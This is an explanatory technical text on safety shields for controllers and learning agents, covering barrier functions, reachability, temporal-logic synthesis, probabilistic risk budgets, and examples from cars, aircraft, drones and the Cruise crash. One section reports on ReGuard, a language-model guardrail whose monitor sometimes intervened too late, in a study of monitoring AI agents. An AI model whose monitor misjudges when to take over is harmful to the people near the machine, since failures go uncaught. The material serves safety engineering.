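The constant γ determines how early the car brakes. The table shows the acceleration limit at 10 m/s, in m/s². "None" means the limit exceeds the car's maximum acceleration of 2.5 m/s².

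| Distance | Margin h | γ = 0.5 | γ = 1 | γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 17.5 m | −0.5 | none | none |
| 25 m | 12.5 m | −1.5 | +1.0 | none |
| 20 m | 7.5 m | −2.5 | −1.0 | none |
| 15 m | 2.5 m | −3.5 | −3.0 | 0 |
| 12.5 m | 0 m | −4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |

A small γ gives early, gentle braking but interferes more often with harmless commands. The gradual filter in the earlier barrier example applied the same principle in discrete time by letting the margin shrink by at most 30% per cycle.

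The proof assumes that the shield adjusts the command continuously. The example car updates its command only every 0.1 seconds, which rules out large values of γ. At 13 metres and 10 m/s, h is 0.5 metres. With γ = 20, the formula permits constant speed. At that speed the car travels 1 metre before the next update and leaves the safe set. With γ = 10, the formula requires a command of −0.5, which just keeps the car inside.

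Ames and colleagues add that the condition brings a system back into the safe set if noise or modelling errors have pushed it out. The car in the braking example cannot recover this way, because once h is negative the formula requires more than full braking. A designer can leave room for recovery by setting a in the formula below the deceleration the brakes can achieve. With a = 3 m/s², the margin at 20 metres falls from 7.5 to 3.3 metres.

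In normal traffic, the choice of h can also require more braking than the car can deliver. In an experiment with small Khepera robots, Ames and colleagues used h = D − τv_f for cruise control, where D is the gap to the vehicle ahead, v_f the follower's speed and τ the minimum time gap. On the boundary of the safe set, a follower closing in on a vehicle at constant speed has to brake at the closing speed divided by τ. With a closing speed of 10 m/s and τ = 2 s, that is 5 m/s², more than the example car can manage. *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems* (2016) therefore treats cruise control and lane keeping together with actuator limits.

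### Computing the set in advance

A fallback chosen by a designer usually gives a smaller safe set than the largest possible one. Hamilton–Jacobi reachability approximates the largest set by working backwards from the failure states to find and exclude every state from which failure is unavoidable. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) explains that the calculation uses a grid over all states, so the amount of computation grows exponentially with the number of state variables. With 100 values per variable, the braking example has 10,000 grid points, but an aircraft model with eight variables has 10¹⁶. For systems with finitely many states, reactive synthesis computes a comparable set, called the winning region.

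Of the three methods, reachability needs a large calculation in advance but little at run time. A barrier function also takes little computation to evaluate, but it can be hard to find for a complicated machine. A predictive filter needs only a small terminal set and does most of its calculation while the machine is running. Schoellig and colleagues also describe model predictive shielding, a variant that needs less computation because it simulates one fixed fallback instead of searching for a plan. It may reject a command that would have been safe with a different escape manoeuvre.

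### Where slowing down is dangerous

Stopping made the car safe in most of the examples so far, as it does in front of a barrier on an empty road, but a car stopped in a motorway lane can be hit from behind. A driver approaching at 30 m/s who takes one second to react and then brakes at 4 m/s² needs 142.5 metres to stop. If a bend hides the stopped car until it is 100 metres away, the driver hits it at about 18 m/s. A terminal set for motorway driving should therefore include the hard shoulder and exclude the traffic lanes, although stopping in a lane may still be the least bad option if the car can no longer steer.

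At a level crossing, the right fallback changes within a few metres. Suppose a 4.5-metre car is travelling at 10 m/s and the danger zone around the tracks is 15 metres long. If the car brakes fully as it enters the zone, it stops on the tracks. If it keeps its speed, it is clear after about 2 seconds. The right fallback is therefore to brake until the last point at which the car can still stop before the zone, and to drive on after that. But driving on works only if there is room on the far side, so the shield has to check for room before the car passes that point. A brake bias that always prefers the lower speed would brake even after that point and could stop the car on the tracks.

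Fixed-wing aircraft cannot stop in flight. In the F-16 experiments in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, the fallback was a 180-degree turn at constant altitude, which takes the aircraft away from a forbidden area. The turn's radius is V²/(g tan φ), where V is the airspeed and φ the bank angle. At 200 m/s and a bank of 60 degrees, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres. An aircraft flying straight at the boundary must therefore start turning at least that far away, plus the distance it covers while rolling into the turn.

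In September 2024, the system completed all 14 test points, including some in which the pilot deliberately tried to exceed the limits. In one test, the pilot pulled hard on the stick, and the measured load exceeded the prescribed maximum by a fraction of a g because the aircraft responded with a delay. These are good results for a real aircraft, but 14 tests cannot establish a low failure rate.

The same method works on a quadrotor, a drone with four propellers, with a different fallback: slowing almost to a stop inside the permitted area. In outdoor tests, the drone stopped from over 100 km/h before reaching a virtual wall. But hovering drains the battery. If the drone has five minutes of power left and the nearest landing site is four minutes away, it can hover safely for at most one minute. The safe set has to account for the battery charge and a route to a landing site, because landing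 immediately could put the drone down on water or on people.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

Leaving the traffic lane can be as dangerous as stopping in it. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet (6 metres), reaching 7.7 miles per hour (3.4 m/s).

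The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated the crash for Cruise and its owner, General Motors, and published its report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. According to the report, the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, and it was programmed to move the car out of traffic after a side collision. In November 2023, Cruise recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision.

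Pulling over was unsafe from the first metre in this state, although it is a sensible fallback after a scrape in a busy lane. A speed cap would not have prevented the injury, because the car was already moving slowly. The shield needed a condition for starting the manoeuvre, such as evidence that nobody was under or beside the car. Without that evidence, the car should stay where it is after a collision, unless it is on a level crossing or somewhere else where staying is clearly more dangerous.

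### When doing nothing causes the crash

Many safeguards for language models respond to danger by refusing to act. Pandya, Bland and colleagues (2025) argue in *From Refusal to Recovery* that refusal does not work as a fallback when the model controls something already in motion. They trained a guardrail called ReGuard to provide both a monitor and a recovery policy.

The training method is reinforcement learning that maximises the smallest margin from failure, rather than the usual sum of rewards. In driving, this margin is the smallest distance to an obstacle or the edge of the road over the whole trip. The same calculation estimates the margin for each proposed action if the recovery policy takes over afterwards. A negative estimate means that failure is unavoidable, so ReGuard replaces the action. ReGuard is a small language model with about one billion parameters, and it receives only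 a text description of the scene.

In the main test, a simulated car travels at a constant 10 m/s past two round obstacles, each with a radius of 10 metres. Every half second, the model chooses left, right or straight ahead. The car has no brakes, and its turning radius is 12 metres. A monitor that checks only the next action is too late to prevent a crash. If the car is heading for the centre of an obstacle, it has to start turning when the edge is still about 8 metres away. But the car travels 5 metres in one step, so the monitor raises no alarm until the edge is within 5 metres, and by then no turn can avoid the obstacle.

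Pandya and colleagues first let each guardrail drive by itself:

| Guardrail | Reached the goal | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Trained with the car's exact position | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Trained on a language model's verdicts on single actions | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

The last two models had no special training for the task, and much stronger models have appeared since. Comparing the second and third rows is more informative, because both guardrails started from the same small model. Training on the eventual outcome worked much better than training on another model's assessment of each action.

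ReGuard's main weakness concerns the definition of a safe fallback. Its monitor classified as unsafe only 56% of the actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy went on to fail. The monitor overestimated what the fallback could still achieve, so it sometimes intervened too late. Pandya and colleagues give no formal guarantee, and a failure rate of 18.8% would be unacceptable in a real car.

The guardrails were also used as shields for three other language models. A monitor that stopped the simulation as soon as it detected danger had the lowest failure rate, but only because stopping ended the trip before the crash. No more cars reached the goal with this monitor than with the unshielded models. Adding a good recovery policy hardly helped, even though that policy reached the goal in 81.9% of trips when it drove from start to finish. The monitor had learned to predict only immediate collisions,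 so it handed over control too late for the policy to prevent a crash. ReGuard had the highest success rate with all three models.

Two further tests involved actions other than steering. In a simulated shop, the agent had to bring a cart below $50 before checkout by removing at most five items, so doing nothing would overspend the budget. ReGuard and GPT-4o each succeeded with seven of eight carts. The small model on which ReGuard was based succeeded with five, but a difference of two carts is weak evidence that ReGuard is better.

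In the other test, ReGuard advised a language model that played a human driver. With its advice, the share of trips that reached the goal rose from 44.9% to 64.2%, and failures fell from 54.7% to 25.4%. When the simulated driver followed only advice that sounded urgent, failures fell less, from 67.8% to 57.1%. ReGuard's prompt included the correct steering action, so this test mainly measured whether it could persuade the driver. If someone else has to carry out the fallback, the shield has to intervene early enough to allow for hesitation or refusal.

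## Shields computed by reactive synthesis

With reactive synthesis, the designer writes down what must never happen and how the machine and its surroundings can behave. An algorithm then computes which commands are safe in each situation. For the shields described so far, the designer instead had to choose a rule, a fallback or a barrier function and then show that it keeps the machine safe.

### Two driving rules in temporal logic

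The algorithm needs rules with an exact meaning. Alshiekh and colleagues write them in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. A formula is true or false of a trace, which is a record of what happens at each step. The main operators are:

- **G p**: p holds now and at every later step.
- **X p**: p holds at the next step.
- **F p**: p holds now or at some later step.
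- **p U q**: q holds at some step, and p holds at every step before that.

With ¬ for "not" and → for "implies", two rules for a car could be:

G ¬crash

G (accelerate → X ¬brake)

The first rule is that the car never crashes. The second is that it never brakes in the step right after accelerating, which spares the passengers a jolt.

Both rules are safety specifications, because a violation always happens after finitely many steps and nothing later can undo it. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, call the part of the trace up to that point a bad prefix. "F arrived" is not a safety specification, because a car that has not arrived yet may still do so. Adding a deadline makes it one. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a drone that must reach its target within 30 minutes. If the drone has not arrived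 when the time is up, the trace so far is a bad prefix.

An algorithm can translate any safety specification in LTL into an automaton, a small machine with finitely many states that follows the trace and enters an error state on a violation. The automaton for the second rule has three states:

| Current state | Car accelerates | Car holds its speed | Car brakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | Locked | Free | Free |
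| Locked | Locked | Free | Error |
| Error | Error | Error | Error |

The automaton contains no physics, so the algorithm also needs an abstraction, a simplified finite-state model of the environment. The abstraction must permit everything the real environment can do, and it may permit more. It can leave out whatever has no effect on safety, such as the car's destination. Alshiekh and colleagues' method also doesn't require the probability of each event, only whether it is possible.

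### From a game to a shield

Alshiekh and colleagues treat driving as a game between the controller and its environment, and compute the shield in five steps:

1. **Combine the two automata.** Each state of the game is a pair consisting of a state of the rule automaton and a state of the abstraction. In each turn, the environment chooses an observation l and the controller then chooses an action a. Together they determine the next game state, δ(g, l, a).
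2. **Mark the unsafe states.** A game state g is unsafe if the rule automaton is in its error state and the environment has so far behaved as the abstraction permits. If the environment has done something that the abstraction excludes, the controller wins automatically.
3. **Work backwards.** The set of losing states begins with the unsafe states. The algorithm adds every state in which the environment can choose an observation after which all of the controller's actions lead to a losing state. It repeats this until a round adds nothing new, which is known as reaching a fixed point.
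4. **Take the rest.** The remaining states form the winning region W. From each of them, the controller can avoid the unsafe states forever, whatever the environment does.
5. **Build the shield.** In state g, after observation l, the shield allows exactly the actions a for which δ(g, l, a) is in W.

The backward computation must end, because the game has finitely many states. According to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, it takes time proportional to the size of the game graph.

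A post-posed shield replaces a forbidden action with a fixed allowed one. The policy can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield then executes the highest-ranked one it allows.

### A braking game by hand

Suppose a car approaches a stationary barrier. The game state is the gap d and the speed v, both whole numbers. In each step, the car changes its speed by −1, 0 or +1. The new speed v′ cannot be negative, and the gap then shrinks by v′. The car crashes if the gap becomes negative. The environment has no choices, because the barrier doesn't move.

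Braking is always the safest action in this game because it leaves the largest gap and the lowest speed. A state is therefore losing in round 1 if the car crashes in the next step despite braking, and in round 2 if braking leads to one of those states. The table shows the lowest losing speed after each round.

| Gap | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
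| 6 | 8 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 10 | 12 | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| 15 | 17 | 10 | 8 | 7 |

Further rounds change nothing for these gaps. At a gap of 10, a car with speed 6 covers 5 + 4 = 9 in two braking steps and crashes in the third. A car with speed 5 covers 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 10 and stops exactly at the barrier.

The result also has a simple formula. A car that chooses v′ covers v′ in this step. If it brakes from then on, it covers v′ − 1, v′ − 2 and so on down to 1. These numbers add up to v′(v′ + 1)/2, so the shield allows an action exactly when

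d ≥ v′(v′ + 1)/2.

At a gap of 10, the highest allowed new speed is 4, because a new speed of 4 needs a gap of exactly 10 and a new speed of 5 needs 15. A car that arrives at this gap with a speed of 5 is still in the winning region, but its only allowed action is to brake.

The synthesised shield is therefore a speed cap. Solving the condition for v′ gives the cap as −½ + √(¼ + 2d), rounded down. This is the earlier speed-cap formula with a deceleration of 1 and a reaction time of half a step. The algorithm finds this cap without anyone deriving it, and no looser cap would be safe.

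### When one cap is not enough

Suppose the designer adds the second rule, so the car may not brake right after accelerating. The game state now also records whether the rule automaton is free or locked. After accelerating to v′, the car has to travel at least one more step at v′ before it can brake. Accelerating therefore requires

d ≥ v′ + v′(v′ + 1)/2 = v′(v′ + 3)/2,

while holding the speed or braking still requires only v′(v′ + 1)/2. At a gap of 10, the car may hold a speed of 4 but may not accelerate beyond 3.

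Neither limit works on its own. Under the higher limit, the car could accelerate from 3 to 4 at a gap of 10. It would then have to hold that speed for a step, which would leave a gap of 2, and it would crash in the next step even if it braked to 3. Under the lower limit, the car could accelerate to 3 at a gap of 10. The gap would shrink to 7, where the cap is 2, so the car would have to brake immediately, which the second rule forbids. The correct shield uses both limits and stores the last action.

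The second rule effectively limits jerk, because it prevents the acceleration from dropping from +1 to −1 in one step. Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026), in *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, study such rules in games whose states record only positions. Their example is a car between two walls, with an environment that can disturb every move. They prove that storing k past positions is always enough for a shield that enforces a rule about the k-th derivative of position, and that in general it needs all k. Jerk is the third derivative, so a jerk rule takes three positions, which are enough to calculate the current speed and the last acceleration. They reduce computation by solving the speed rules first, then ignoring all losing speeds when they solve the rules for acceleration and jerk.

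A second road user can make any speed cap unsuitable, even without the rule about braking. Suppose the car is 3 units from a tram line with a speed of 3, and a tram will reach the crossing at the end of this step and stop there. If the car slows to 2, it can stop at the line. If it accelerates to 4, it crosses before the tram arrives, ignoring the car's length. If it holds its speed, it reaches the line too fast to stop and hits the tram. The shield must allow 2 and 4 but forbid 3, and no cap can do that. If the abstraction permits the tram to arrive earlier, the shield must account for that and forbid 4 as well.

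### Two proofs and their dependence on the abstraction

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield is correct and that it interferes as little as possible.

The correctness proof follows the earlier argument for fallbacks, with the winning region in place of the set S. The game must start in this region for a shield to exist, and the shield allows only actions that keep the game there. At least one such action exists whatever the environment does. The car therefore never breaks a rule unless the environment first does something that the abstraction excludes.

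The proof of minimal interference starts from an action that the shield blocks. The action leaves the winning region, so the environment can force a violation within finitely many steps, using only moves that the abstraction permits. Alshiekh and colleagues construct an environment that is consistent with everything observed so far and gives every permitted move a positive probability. In this environment, the blocked action would create a positive probability of a violation, whatever the controller did afterwards. A shield that has to be safe in every environment that fits the abstraction must therefore block the action.

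A minimal shield blocks as little as the information in its abstraction permits, so a coarse abstraction can make it much stricter, even overcautious. Suppose the abstraction of the braking game records only whether the gap is between 0 and 4, 5 and 9, or 10 and 14. After each step, the algorithm has to assume the smallest gap in the band, which lowers the speed cap in the band from 10 to 14 from 4 to 2.

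An abstraction that omits something possible is more dangerous. If the model assumes that braking always lowers the speed by 1, the proof does not apply on an icy road where braking has less effect. Step 2 counts a broken assumption as a win for the controller, so the original shield guarantees nothing afterwards. Later researchers have built shields that adapt when an assumption fails.

### The experiments of 2017

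Alshiekh and colleagues used a hot-water tank as their main example. The tank holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres per second flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve has to keep each new setting for at least three seconds. In LTL, the rule for closing it is

G ((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close)),

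where ∧ means "and".

The combined game had 602 states, and the algorithm built the shield in less than a second. The shield does not allow the valve to open when the level is above 93. If the valve opens at 93 and nothing flows out, the level can rise by 6 litres in three seconds, to 99. An open valve may not close until the level has reached 4, because up to 3 litres can flow out before it may open again. The algorithm found both limits, so nobody had to work them out in advance. The learner's task was to save energy. It found the best policy with or without the shield, but much sooner with it.

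In another experiment, a simulated car learned to drive clockwise around a block in an area of 480 by 480 pixels. In each step it moved 3 pixels and could turn by at most 7.5 degrees, so its tightest turn had a radius of about 23 pixels. The shield's only input was which side of the car had a wall less than 60 pixels away. The algorithm built this shield in 2 seconds. The car with the shield never crashed, even during training, and learned faster than the car without one, which was still crashing at the end.

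Alshiekh and colleagues also used shields in two grid worlds and in the video game Seaquest. One grid contained bombs, and a robot could stay on a bomb for at most two steps in a row. In the other, the robot shared the grid with a moving opponent, and only the learner that submitted a ranking of three actions and received no penalty for corrections found the shortest route.

These tests showed that synthesis works with learning, but on very simple problems. The car moved at a constant speed, and the only obstacles were walls.

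### When no action is completely safe

If the environment in the braking game can choose whether the brakes work each time, it can make them fail every time. A moving car is then never certain to stop, so the shield only allows the car to stand still.

Probabilistic shields avoid this by using a Markov decision process, a model that gives the probability of each outcome of each action. Pranger and Könighofer (2026), in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, define the risk of action a in state s as

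risk(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · m(s′).

The sum runs over all possible next states s′, and m(s′) is the lowest violation probability that any policy could achieve from s′. The risk is therefore the probability of a violation if the controller takes this action and acts as safely as possible from then on. The shield allows the action if its risk does not exceed a threshold.

If each attempt to brake has a 1% chance of failing, a car that holds a speed of 4 at a gap of 10 has to brake successfully four times in a row. The risk of a crash is 1 − 0.99⁴, or about 3.9%. At a speed of 3, the car crashes only after at least two failures, and the risk is about 0.02%. With a risk threshold of 1%, the speed cap at this gap is 3 instead of 4.

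*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends limiting the calculation to a fixed number of steps, such as the length of a mission, because over unlimited time even an event with a tiny probability at each step will eventually happen.

### Small risks that add up

A threshold for each action does not limit the total risk. Suppose the risk of a crash may not exceed 1% per trip, and overtaking a truck has a risk of 0.1%. A shield that checks each action separately allows every overtaking manoeuvre, because each one stays below 1% if the car drives perfectly safely afterwards. After 20 manoeuvres, the total risk is about 2%.

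*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* poses a puzzle in which an action B is risky, and a policy stays within the permitted total risk only if it takes B at most once. The shield could always allow B, allow it only if the policy has not taken it before, or never allow it. The authors choose to always allow it, and acknowledge that a policy may then take B at every step and exceed the limit. They argue that counting past risks would restrict the policy because of dangers it has already survived.

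Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that a shield cannot always be both safe and permissive. A safe shield keeps the total risk of every policy within a set limit, and a permissive shield does not change any policy that is already within it. The classical shield has both properties when the limit is zero. For every limit between 0 and 1, however, there is a five-state model in which no shield has both.

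A driving example illustrates the proof. Suppose traffic sends a car left or right with equal probability. On either road, the car can overtake at a 2% risk or stay behind at no risk, and the limit for the trip is 1%. A policy that overtakes on only one of the roads, whether left or right, has a total risk of 1%. A permissive shield must leave both such policies unchanged, so it has to allow overtaking on each road. But then it also allows a policy that overtakes on both, whose total risk is 2%. The shield cannot distinguish these policies because it observes what the policy does only on the road the car takes.

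Heck and colleagues therefore consider shields with weaker guarantees. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible wherever the shield could not observe it, while a pessimistic shield assumes it would have acted as unsafely as possible. A saturated shield is safe but would become unsafe if it allowed any further policy.

| Shield | Overtaking on the left | Overtaking on the right | Highest total risk |
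|---|---|---|---|
| Optimistic | Allowed | Allowed | 2% |
| Pessimistic | Blocked | Blocked | 0% |
| Saturated (one of several) | Allowed | Blocked | 1% |

To approach a saturated shield, the method starts with a shield that allows only the safest actions and adds recorded choices one at a time, keeping each only if the worst-case total risk stays within the limit. The order matters, because once the shield allows overtaking on the left, it can never allow it on the right. The method can also add choices while the system is in use, but only between trips. If the shield changed during a trip, it would allow overtaking on whichever side the car chose, and the total risk would again be 2%.

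The shields were tested on small simulated tasks. In one drone delivery task, the limit on the probability of a crash was 20%, and the policy did not account for safety.

| Shield | Choices left unchanged | Probability of a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Classical | 20.7% | 0% |
| Threshold for each action | 100% | 24.0% |
| Built during use | 53.8% | 16.0% |
| Built from recorded choices | 65.6% | 20.0% |

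The threshold for each action had no effect here, since the crash probability was 24.0% with or without the shield. In a power-management task, the same kind of shield let the probability of failure reach 47.9% when the limit was 1%. The new shields were fast enough for many machines, as the slowest combination handled about 700 decisions per second. None needed more than 500 megabytes of extra memory.

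### Risk budgets

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoided the conflict by requiring more information from the policy. Their shield keeps a budget, the probability of a violation still permitted. With each action, the policy also specifies a budget for every possible next state. The average of these budgets, weighted by the probability of each state, may not exceed the current budget. In the overtaking example, the policy starts with 1%. It can assign 2% to the left road and 0% to the right, or the reverse, but not 2% to both.

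The shield provably admits all safe policies and only safe policies. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' theorem, which concerns shields that receive only the policy's choices along the path taken. The policy must be able to handle budgets, so this shield cannot simply be attached to a finished driving network.

*Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses a similar quantity, the "safety level", and has the agent choose the levels of the next states. *ProSh* (2025) attaches a risk budget to each state for learners that have no model of their environment, though its conditions hold only approximately. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues estimate the unknown probabilities from samples, as ranges that contain the true values with high confidence. The shield uses the worst value in each range, so it becomes less strict as more samples narrow the ranges.

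*RECREG* (2026) divides the risk over time instead. The shielded policy meets the overall risk limit if a safe backup policy meets it from the start and the risk budgets of all steps add up to no more than that limit. For a limit of 1%, the budgets could be 0.5%, 0.25%, 0.125% and so on. This is simple to check, but after ten steps the budget is below 0.001%, so the shield allows hardly any risk.

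### Real numbers and arithmetic

The shields above use whole numbers or true-or-false values, while a car's speed and steering angle vary continuously. A designer could replace each numerical comparison with a true-or-false variable, but the resulting shield might require something impossible. *Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, gives an example from an engine controller, where one rule requires the error in the air-fuel ratio to be below 0.2 and another requires it to be below 0.02. If the algorithm treats the two comparisons as independent, the shield may require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2.

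Their method identifies such combinations during synthesis and removes them from the game. At runtime, a linear-programming solver finds numbers that satisfy the remaining conditions. Any error between −0.2 and 0.2 might satisfy the rule, but a value that jumps around in that range could upset the engine. Wu and colleagues therefore first predict a value based on the recent past, and use the solver only if the prediction breaks a rule.

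*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2024) allows arithmetic within the temporal rules. In its example, the environment sets x and the controller sets y. If x is below 10, the next y must be above 9, and if x is at least 10, the current y may not exceed x. If x was 5 in the last step and is 10 now, the only permitted whole number for y is 10, so the shield replaces a proposal of 11 with 10. When several values are permitted, the shield can choose the one closest to the proposal, which is a projection.

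Rodríguez and colleagues offer two versions of the shield. One computes a single winning strategy and corrects any output that differs from it, even a safe one. The other uses the whole winning region and intervenes less, but takes longer to compute and is harder to interpret.

### Limits of scale

Every additional variable multiplies the number of states. With gaps from 0 to 100 and speeds from 0 to 30, the braking game has 3,131 states. Adding a second vehicle with its own gap and speed raises the total to almost 10 million, and a third raises it to about 31 billion. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* reports that the best methods can handle billions of states but that real applications may need far more. A busy junction can easily have more than three road users, so a designer has to simplify the model, which makes the shield stricter.

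In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) compute the shield while the system runs, instead of solving the whole game in advance. Between decisions, the shield examines only the states the system could reach in the next few steps. For a service robot in a corridor, for example, it must work out which turns are safe before the robot reaches the end. They tested the method on a two-player version of the computer game Snake.

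A short look-ahead can miss a danger. In the braking game, a car with a speed of 6 at a gap of 10 can avoid a crash for two steps by braking, so a two-step check detects no danger even though a crash in the third step is already unavoidable. The method also has no guaranteed maximum computing time. Könighofer and colleagues therefore recommend it only where the system can wait for a late result. A robot in a corridor can wait, unlike a car on a motorway.

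### Tools in 2026

Pranger and Könighofer attribute the limited use of shields mainly to a lack of convenient software. To their knowledge, their program Tempest is the only available tool that synthesises shields for probabilistic environments. Until recently, users had to connect it to their learning software by hand. In 2026 Pranger and Könighofer released TempestPy, a Python library that works with Gymnasium, a standard interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. The library calculates the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then blocks actions whose risk exceeds the threshold. If every action in a state exceeds it, the library allows only the least risky ones.

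Writing the model is still difficult. Pranger and Könighofer provide MiniGridSafe, a collection of grid worlds that generates its own models, including slippery floors and hostile opponents. In one test, an agent crossing a slippery floor next to lava still fell into the lava a few times during training, with thresholds of 1% and 0.1% per action. This is consistent with small risks adding up.

TempestPy stores every state of the model individually, so it can handle only small problems. Pranger and Könighofer plan to add symbolic methods, which describe many states at once, and automatic models for robot simulators.

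Outside such prepared environments, the user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. For a real car, this function would depend on perception. If it reports a gap of 15 when the true gap is 10, the braking game's shield allows a speed of 5. One step later the true gap is 5, and the car can no longer stop in time, even if every later measurement is correct.

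## What each kind of shield guarantees

The claim that a shielded system will not cause harm rests on six premises. A proof about the shield establishes some of them, and the shield's designers have to assume, check or test the others.

| Premise | Synthesised shield | Hand-written transform |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The specification captures the harm | Assumed | Assumed, often without a written specification |
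| 2. The model covers everything that can happen | Assumed | Assumed |
| 3. The sensors report the state correctly | Assumed, though the model can include a known error | Assumed, though a margin can cover a known error |
| 4. The system starts in the safe set | Easy to check | Easy to check if the safe set has a formula |
| 5. A safe command always exists | Proved by construction | Provable for one well-derived limit, often not for several |
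| 6. The machine executes commands in time | Assumed, though the model can include a known delay | Assumed, though the formula can include a reaction time |

### Specification, model and sensors

A synthesised shield enforces its formula, but the formula may leave out a harm that matters. Corsi, Mallik and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Dynamic Shielding for Parametric Safety Specifications*, built shields that keep a robot from ever hitting an obstacle. In their simulations the robot sometimes got stuck, which the specification allowed because a stationary robot doesn't hit obstacles. On a motorway, stopping could cause a crash. A steering guard's specification, that lateral acceleration stays below A, is also incomplete, because a car can crash while meeting it and can sometimes avoid a crash by exceeding A.

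A formal specification has the advantage that an algorithm can test whether its requirements are compatible. Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning*, use the example of a mine pump. The pump must run after the water rises too high but stay off after methane appears, because pumping could then cause an explosion. When they added the requirement that high water must always clear eventually, no controller could satisfy all the requirements, since the methane might never go away. They had to add the assumption that the mine is repeatedly free of methane for two steps in a row. A designer who wrote down only the pumping rules might never have noticed that clearing the water depends on this assumption.

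A speed cap depends on the second premise as much as a synthesised shield does. The guarantee of a cap for a stationary obstacle holds only if the brakes deliver at least the assumed deceleration and nothing enters the clear distance ahead. These two conditions are easier to check than a model of a whole junction. Designers can widen the model to cover small deviations. Corsi and colleagues let an unknown disturbance move their robot by up to 0.01 units in each direction at every step, and their shield is safe for every disturbance in that range.

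Designers can treat a known measurement error in the same way. If a distance reading of 20 metres may be wrong by 1 metre, they should calculate the speed cap from 19 metres, which lowers the cap from 12.6 to 12.3 m/s. No margin covers a pedestrian whom the sensors miss. Patiño Idarraga and colleagues state that their guard's corrections are safe only if the hazard is perceived correctly.

### Starting state and timing

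A shield's guarantee holds only if the system starts inside the safe set. If a shield is switched on when a car is travelling at 20 m/s and is 30 metres from a stationary obstacle, no shield can brake in time. Corsi and colleagues' algorithm tests the starting state and reports a failure if it lies outside the safe set. A speed cap allows the same test, because a car with speed v, braking deceleration a and distance d to the obstacle is in the safe set if v²/(2a) ≤ d. A fixed time-to-collision threshold provides no such test.

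The problem can return during the journey, because a newly detected obstacle may put the car outside the safe set. Corsi and colleagues avoid this by treating everything beyond the robot's view as an obstacle, so the robot can always stay within the area it has already seen. If the view from a new position leaves the robot without a safe command, it keeps using the previous shield until a new one works. This is safe only if the obstacles are stationary, because something that drives into the previously clear area would invalidate the old shield.

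Timing errors can also make a correct shield fail. In the braking game, the shield allows a speed of 4 at a gap of 10, which is just enough distance for the car to stop at the barrier. If the brakes respond one step late, the car covers 4 + 4 + 3 = 11 and crashes. The designer can prevent this by storing the pending command in the game state, though this adds states. For a hand-written cap, the designer can account for the delay with the reaction time ρ.

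### A safe command at every step

Synthesis proves the fifth premise automatically, because the winning region contains only states with at least one safe command. A person can prove the same for a simple rule. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, give the example of a train at position x and speed v that must stop before a point e. It can brake at B or accelerate at A, and at most T seconds pass before it can choose again. The shield always allows braking, but allows acceleration only if

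x + vT + ½AT² + (v + AT)² / (2B) ≤ e.

The left side is the point where the train would stop if it accelerated for one whole cycle and then braked. With the example car's values and a cycle of 0.1 seconds, a car travelling at 10 m/s needs about 14.1 metres of clear road to accelerate.

The proof uses the condition x + v²/(2B) ≤ e, which means that the train can still stop in time, and has three parts:

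1. **The condition implies safety.** If it holds, x cannot be greater than e.
2. **Every allowed command preserves it.** During braking, the left side stays constant, because the train's progress equals the reduction in its braking distance. The shield allows acceleration only if the condition will still hold at the end of the cycle.
3. **An allowed command always exists.** Braking is always allowed.

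Engineers can check each part in KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software with physical motion. This one-line rule therefore has a guarantee as strong as a synthesised shield's, and it works with exact speeds and distances instead of a grid.

### Two correct limits and too little grip

Several rules that are each correct may still leave the car without a safe command. Braking and cornering share the tyres' grip and act at right angles, so a car that brakes at a_x while cornering at a_y must satisfy

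√(a_x² + a_y²) ≤ μg.

On the wet road from the steering-guard example, the limit is 4.4 m/s², so a speed cap based on braking at 4 m/s² and a steering guard that permits 3 m/s² of lateral acceleration are each correct on their own. But at 20 m/s, a bend with a 133-metre radius requires the full 3 m/s², which leaves √(4.4² − 3²) ≈ 3.2 m/s² for braking, less than the speed cap relies on.

As the car slows down, cornering requires less grip and the car can brake harder. Even so, it needs about 52 metres to stop in this bend, but the speed cap allowed for only 50. If an obstacle is 50 metres ahead, the car hits it at about 3.8 m/s even though it was within both limits.

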